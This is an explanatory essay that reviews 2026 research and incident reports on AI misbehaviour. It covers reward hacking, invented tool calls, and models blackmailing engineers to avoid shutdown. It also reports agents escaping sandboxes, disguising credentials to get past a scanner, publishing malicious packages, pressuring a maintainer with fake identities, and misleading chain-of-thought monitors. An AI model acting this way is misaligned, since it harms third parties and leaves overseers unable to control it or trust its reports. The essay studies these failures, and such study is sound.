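OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind OpenAI found in about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

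OpenAI studied these conversations to test a way of predicting misbehaviour before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. They take real conversations with an older model and remove its last reply.
2. The new model writes a replacement.
3. An automated audit searches the replacements for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
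4. A grader model, which can also read the new model's chain of thought, counts the known kinds.
5. After release, the same grader counts them in real conversations.

Applied to GPT-5.1 in hindsight, the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. The researchers then forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. These are the results for three behaviours that involve tools or unfinished work, per 100,000 replies:

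| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The forecast correctly predicted that false statements about tool results would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall sharply, but the rate more than tripled. In about 700,000 replies, the forecast rate would produce about 12 cases of calculator hacking, while the observed rate would produce about 246.

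Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, none of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8. GPT-5.4 therefore engaged in calculator hacking far less often in the simulation than in the real product, even in the same conversations.

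This suggests that calculator hacking depends on details of the software around the model. But the simulated browser may have made the hacking harder to do, in which case the low rate is weak evidence about the model.

Calculator hacking is rare, occurring in about one in 2,800 GPT-5.4 replies. It still matters for oversight because a log that records only the number of web calls would make these replies look better researched than they are.

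### The Reasoning Trap

A reward can also teach a model to call tools that don't exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured this with 296 tools and two tests:

- In the *no-tool test*, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has no tools at all.
- In the *distractor test*, the user describes a task that needs a missing tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

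In both tests, the right response is to say that the task is impossible with the tools available. A judge model marked a response as a failure if the tested model invented a tool or used the irrelevant one. For example, a model asked for the current time in a village might invent a function called `get_current_time` and then invent its output.

One study used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks. The first had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and the second called tools directly.

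| Model | Failures, no-tool test | Failures, distractor test | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model trained with written reasoning became better at using tools, and its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool calls rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than 3 points, so it did not simply become worse at doing what users asked.

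Yin and colleagues conclude that the failures are associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. They compared versions with and without reasoning, using the same data, reward and settings, but the version without reasoning gained only 0.06 in reward, compared with 0.23 for the other. It may therefore have invented fewer calls partly because training had changed it less. Comparing the two at the same level of reward would separate these explanations.

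Training on school mathematics without tools also increased failures on both tests, which is better evidence that the problem is not just a habit of calling tools. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning failed more often too. The Qwen version failed 74.3% of the time on the no-tool test, against 34.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. That comparison is weaker because the Qwen version started from a different base model, specialised in mathematics.

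The newer Qwen3 models can reason or answer directly, which allows a comparison within one model:

| Model | No-tool test, reasoning off → on | Distractor test, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Turning reasoning on raised the failure rate in every case, but even then both models failed the no-tool test much less often than the older Qwen2.5-7B did before its extra training. Evidently, a model can learn to reason without learning to invent tools most of the time.

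Instructing the trained model not to use unavailable tools lowered its failure rate on the no-tool test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Yin and colleagues then tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. When the right tool was missing, the better response stated that it was missing. The pairs also included cases where the tool was available and the better response used it, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

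DPO lowered the failure rate to 55.8% on the no-tool test and 71.4% on the distractor test, but it also lowered the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. It reversed a little over 60% of the increase in failures and nearly half the gain in skill. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental and unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from two remedies tested on one small model. A more direct remedy would be to include impossible tasks in the reinforcement learning itself and reward the model for identifying them.

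### Whether learned misbehaviour spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned in training could lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way also misbehaves in unrelated ways. Misbehaviour that spreads like this is harder to find and fix than misbehaviour confined to one kind of task.

OpenAI found evidence of a narrower effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model in the o3-mini family that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on the tests for programming tasks. This model and the models it was compared with all scored 0% on the main test of broad misalignment. When the researchers then looked for subtler effects, they found that the model's deception about tools increased during training, while it decreased in a similar model that did not learn to cheat.

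This result may help explain why a pre-release version of o3 falsely claimed to have run code on a laptop. Cheating on a test and falsely claiming to have run code both make work look successful when it is not. The habit spread to a related behaviour without making the model hostile in general.

Training can also make models less likely to refuse harmful tasks, even when the training itself contains no cheating or harmful tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained models to imitate harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them harmful tasks.

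| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
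| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not tested | Not tested | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but this partly reflects greater skill. Llama's success rate on harmless web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, so it would probably have completed more harmful ones even if its willingness had not changed. Refusals, which are a better measure of willingness, fell in all five models tested on code. On web tasks, they fell only in Llama and rose slightly in the other two models.

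Training probably reduced refusals by changing how the model's responses began. Before training, every refusal that Llama gave on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The training demonstrations always began with an action, so the trained model gave high probability to words that start a task and rarely began with a refusal. When Hahm and colleagues forced its responses to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

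They then had another model propose better openings and kept those that stopped harmful tasks without stopping harmless ones. Across models, the best openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code, and lowered performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%. Since a few words could restore so many refusals, the models had probably kept their ability to refuse, but training had made it harder to trigger.

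These demonstrations involved no reward, so imitation alone can weaken refusals. Developers therefore can't solve the whole problem by correcting their graders.

### Training against learned misbehaviour

One remedy is to train a model on situations like those in which it misbehaved. Anthropic tried this after Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model took the unethical option in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

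| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with such explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 0–1% |

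Examples of good actions had little effect without the reasons for them. The conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much data, even though they contained no tool calls and the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI.

The more important result came from a separate automated audit of many other situations, where training on advice reduced misbehaviour but training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not. Anthropic saw the same difference in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training on a test can therefore make the test useless without making the model much safer.

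Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary harmful chat requests produced a smaller improvement, even though the tools were no use for the requests. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, which may be why its good behaviour in chat did not fully extend to using tools.

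Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to this gap rather than to bad rewards, partly because alignment continued to improve during reinforcement learning. However, that experiment used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness. It shows that those tasks did not cause the problem, but it does not rule out tasks that reward finished code or correct answers as a cause. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training tasks encourage it.

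Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AIs mostly disappeared once the model learned to reason. In realistic tests with chat and tools, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

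The disagreement may come from the training that followed the documents. Anthropic used conversations and harmlessness tasks that supported the same values, while OpenAI used reasoning training. The two companies also used different models and documents, so these results don't show which difference mattered.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is more consistent with the failure of training on test-like dilemmas than with the success of training on advice. Lindsey was also writing seven months later, when Anthropic had more experience with the newer methods. The wider problem remained after blackmail was removed, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in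 *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Habit, drive or goal

The word "misaligned" covers several different things that training could produce, and they call for different responses:

- A *local habit* is a response to particular cues, such as opening the browser when a question contains a sum.
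- A *drive to finish* is a tendency to complete the current task, or appear to, by whatever means are available.
- A *lasting goal* is an aim that persists across tasks and that the model would pursue even at the expense of the task in hand.

Calculator hacking looks like a habit, because a training error can explain it and its frequency seems to depend on the surrounding software. The loss of refusals after harmless demonstrations also looks like a habit, since changing the first words of a response reversed much of the loss. The invented tool calls are harder to classify. They appeared after training on mathematics, so they are not a response to one kind of task, but a habit of always answering confidently could explain them.

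There is also good evidence that models have a drive to finish tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several incidents partly to models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of a model trained for long tasks gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

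Training may teach models to try to appear successful rather than to succeed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mainly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that skipped the hardest parts of large tasks and then claimed to have finished. They usually skipped parts that a program could not easily check. The essay attributes this behaviour to rewards on hard-to-check tasks, where a grader may notice a visible failure but miss an omission.

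The researcher often gave the models very difficult tasks to do alone for long periods, so these problems are probably less common in ordinary use. But group scoring would produce this pattern. If a grader gives an attempt 0.6 when the model admits a gap and 0.8 when it hides the same gap, training favours hiding it, even if no developer wanted that.

Evidence for lasting goals is much weaker. When the researcher asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not. A model with a settled plan to deceive its user would have reason to maintain the deception. The essay concludes that most of the behaviour comes from a mixture of learned rules of thumb, not from a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage.

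The blackmail tests do not show that the model has a lasting goal. In one example, the model reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from serving American interests, but the test had given it that aim. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI had a name other than Claude. If the model carried the same aim into every situation, its behaviour should depend less on the AI's name.

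The Redwood essay describes one way a drive could still develop into something more dangerous. As tasks become longer and graders judge results weeks later, training could favour models that keep their work looking successful until then, by tampering with records if necessary. Developers also choose training methods whose models behave well in use. This could favour a model that cheats during training and hides the tendency elsewhere, as a model with a hidden long-term goal might. These are arguments about future training, and none of the experiments above shows a drive developing in this way.

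Experiments could separate the three explanations:

| Change to the task | Local habit | Drive to finish | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the same function through a different tool | Misbehaviour mostly disappears | Misbehaviour continues in a new form | Misbehaviour continues if it serves the goal |
| Block the shortcut | The model does the work or reports failure | The model looks for another shortcut | The model looks for another shortcut or waits for a better chance |
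| State that an honest report of failure is a full success | Little change | Much less misbehaviour | Little change, except for show |
| Offer an advantage in later tasks that ruins the current one | The model ignores it | The model ignores it | The model takes it if it serves the goal |

The last of these changes is the most informative, because only a model with a lasting goal would have a reason to fail at its current task. Researchers would have to try many possible advantages, since they would not know the goal in advance.

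A model with a lasting goal might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Experiments built from real conversations would therefore be harder for a model to recognise, though they rarely contain opportunities that would reveal a hidden goal.

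Researchers can also examine a model's activations. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought. If the same internal pattern preceded calculator hacking, invented tools and false claims of success, that would be evidence that one drive underlies all three. Different patterns, each tied to its own cue, would suggest separate habits that developers could remove one at a time.

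## Unwanted actions by tool-using systems in deployment

In training, a developer can usually undo a model's actions by resetting the environment after each attempt. In deployment, the same model acts on live systems, where a reset cannot undo a payment or a published message. Deployment includes the work that AI companies give their own models before release.

Live tools also fail in ways that training tasks may not include. A website can reject a login or start charging for its data, and the model then has to report the problem or look for another way to do the task. Its options depend on its permissions, which are often broader than the task requires. For example, a loan assistant might need to read only one customer's account, but a developer may give it a staff login because that is quicker to set up.

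Long runs give rare mistakes more chances to happen. If a model makes an unwanted call once in 10,000 calls, independently each time, a run of 10 calls has a 0.1% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 500 calls has a 4.9% chance. Repeated attempts to get past a barrier also add to the risk. If the barrier stops 99% of attempts, a model that gives up after one attempt gets through 1% of the time, but a model that makes 100 independent attempts gets through 63% of the time. Ending the run after the first blocked attempt would keep the chance at 1%.

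OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all published evidence in 2026 on whether a model that lacks a permission it needs will stop or look for a way around the restriction.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw behaviour that pre-release evaluations had missed. According to OpenAI, the model often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

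In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit work publicly on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

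The model prioritized text from an outside source over its user's instruction, though nobody was attacking it. Prompt injection exploits the same failure.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A sequence like this can pass checks that examine each call separately.

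OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions, partly by teaching it to remember instructions throughout long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged every missed action to be of low severity. Some of those judgements seem to be based on the outcome. In one case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model explored its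 owner's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some machines belonging to other employees.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The published replay results show that the safeguards catch more bad actions, but they don't show whether the model attempts fewer.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

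At least one unwanted action occurred during ordinary work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, says that Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, as it should have. The evidence therefore favours the more pessimistic prediction, at least for these cases.

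The false tip to the police seems to have had a different cause. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a message suggesting it had seen someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

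Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The model had no restriction to work around, so training it to be less persistent might not have helped. A harness that allowed only listed actions, such as reading pages, would have blocked the submission even if no one had anticipated a police form.

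The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. A complete log gives little protection if nobody reads the relevant part for that long. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report, although known cases are easier to catch than new ones. It is also moving internal agents to more tightly contained systems and acknowledges that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

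### Security tests that reached real targets

The most serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where models must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden data. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents.

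Anthropic later found a fourth case. According to its September assessment, an outside partner had built all the tests involved. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

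UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

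Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

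The institute accepts part of the blame. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and it had no instruction to leave real people alone. But in some runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the limits.

These cases differ in how close they are to ordinary use:

| Incident | Setting | Instructions or limits | Effect outside |
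|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contest entry | Internal evaluation | Post results only to Slack | Others copied the published method |
| State agency's database | A researcher's own project | The agency charged for access | The model got data without paying |
| Police tip | Automated test on live websites | A list of banned actions that left out forms | The police website marked it as spam |
| Malicious package | Security test, open to the internet by mistake | No internet access | 15 systems installed it |
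| Open-source project | Security test, open to the internet on purpose | No rule against contacting people | The maintainer rejected the code |

Only the database case in the table clearly comes from everyday work, and it is far less serious than the two security-test cases. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its security incidents unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

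### Whether the models thought their targets were real

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, so Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

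The new evidence came partly from *resampling*, in which researchers edit what a model can see at some point in a recorded run and restart it from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 shown a single tool result, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise that the result came from a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

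Other Claude models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was within the scope of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its targets were real, but it continued in most reruns.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same pattern in simulated copies of the UK institute's test. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the people involved were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

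Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the main incidents, they caught all except the malicious package, which they missed because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A chain of thought usually helps a monitor, but here the monitors would have done better to ignore the model's explanation and check where the package was going.

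### Over-persistence or early instrumental behaviour

Anthropic's assessment supports the fairly reassuring interpretation that models pursue assigned tasks too persistently. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight in the four incidents it assessed. If persistence is the problem, developers can give models fewer permissions and train them to stop and ask.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, also emphasises the task the system was given. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She thinks that describing this as an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made it possible.

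Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, takes a more worried view of OpenAI's account and sees in it an early form of *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as access and freedom from interruption, because these are useful for almost any goal. A model that breaks out of its sandbox to submit a contest entry has an ordinary goal, but it has already treated a safeguard as an obstacle.

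Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but objects to relying on it. Mowshowitz finds it hard to believe that the model simply forgot it was supposed to stay in its sandbox, and so argues that helping it remember instructions cannot be the whole remedy. The monitor catches attempts but doesn't remove the model's motivation to make them, and a more capable model will find gaps that nobody has anticipated. Further training against the failures that people notice could also teach the model to hide them.

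Both readings can explain the main observations:

| Observation | Over-persistence | Early instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model explained openly how it got past the scanner | It was trying to finish the task, not to deceive anyone | It had not yet learned that openness gets it stopped |
| Mythos 5 edited its activity when challenged | It used a normal tactic for the attack it was attempting | Concealment is useful whenever people might interfere |
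| Models from several companies behave this way | The companies train on similar tasks | Capable systems find the same means useful for any goal |
| Newer Claude models attack less often in simulations | Better training works | They may behave better because they recognise a test |

A drive to finish the current task would be enough for either reading, so neither requires a lasting goal. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers can weaken that drive or only contain it.

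The evidence that training helps is encouraging but incomplete. In a simulated security task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, though it never found a single root cause. However, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests.

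The open-source case is the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading. Anthropic's finding that its models neither hid their actions nor worked with other agents did not cover that case. In it, one agent covered its tracks and left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents used. But the agents were carrying out a security exercise, and human attackers also use fake identities and share their tools, so the same behaviour during a statistics project would be much stronger evidence.

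Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent such behaviour but still can't. This suggests that the problem is difficult, but not that it is permanent.

Over-persistence describes the known incidents well, but that does not mean the problem is easy to correct. To show that it is, developers would need evidence that models attempt fewer unwanted actions in situations they cannot recognise as tests, and OpenAI's replay does not provide it. Narrower permissions are worthwhile because they limit the damage whatever the model's motives, but they become less reliable if models keep getting better at finding gaps in them.

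### Missing rates and uncertain motives

In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 went outside the limits in 21% of its runs. The 95% interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because some agents reused what others had left behind. The figure also applies only to a hard, partly misconfigured hacking task with the filters off. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

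In a wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it knew about, which involved seven runs. That is about one run in 70 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real target. A useful rate would count only runs in which the model met a restriction and could have got around it.

Figures from routine monitoring are rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that under 0.01% of completions circumvented restrictions. If each completion is one step of a run, a rate just under 0.01% could still affect nearly 5% of 500-step runs. Ordinary coding sessions provide better figures for overselling than for unauthorised actions.

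Incident reports also include only what someone noticed. The UK institute discovered its incident through general network monitoring, and Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained its fourth incident. Mowshowitz points out that models have mostly escaped their sandboxes to hand in finished work, which makes the escapes easy to notice. Escapes for other reasons might be harder to notice.

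Motives are even harder to establish. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, so researchers cannot determine what it believed just by asking it. Its activations gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. The UK institute could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

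Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Those transcripts could help estimate the missing rates because they may include runs in which a model met a restriction and stopped, which incident reports almost never cover.
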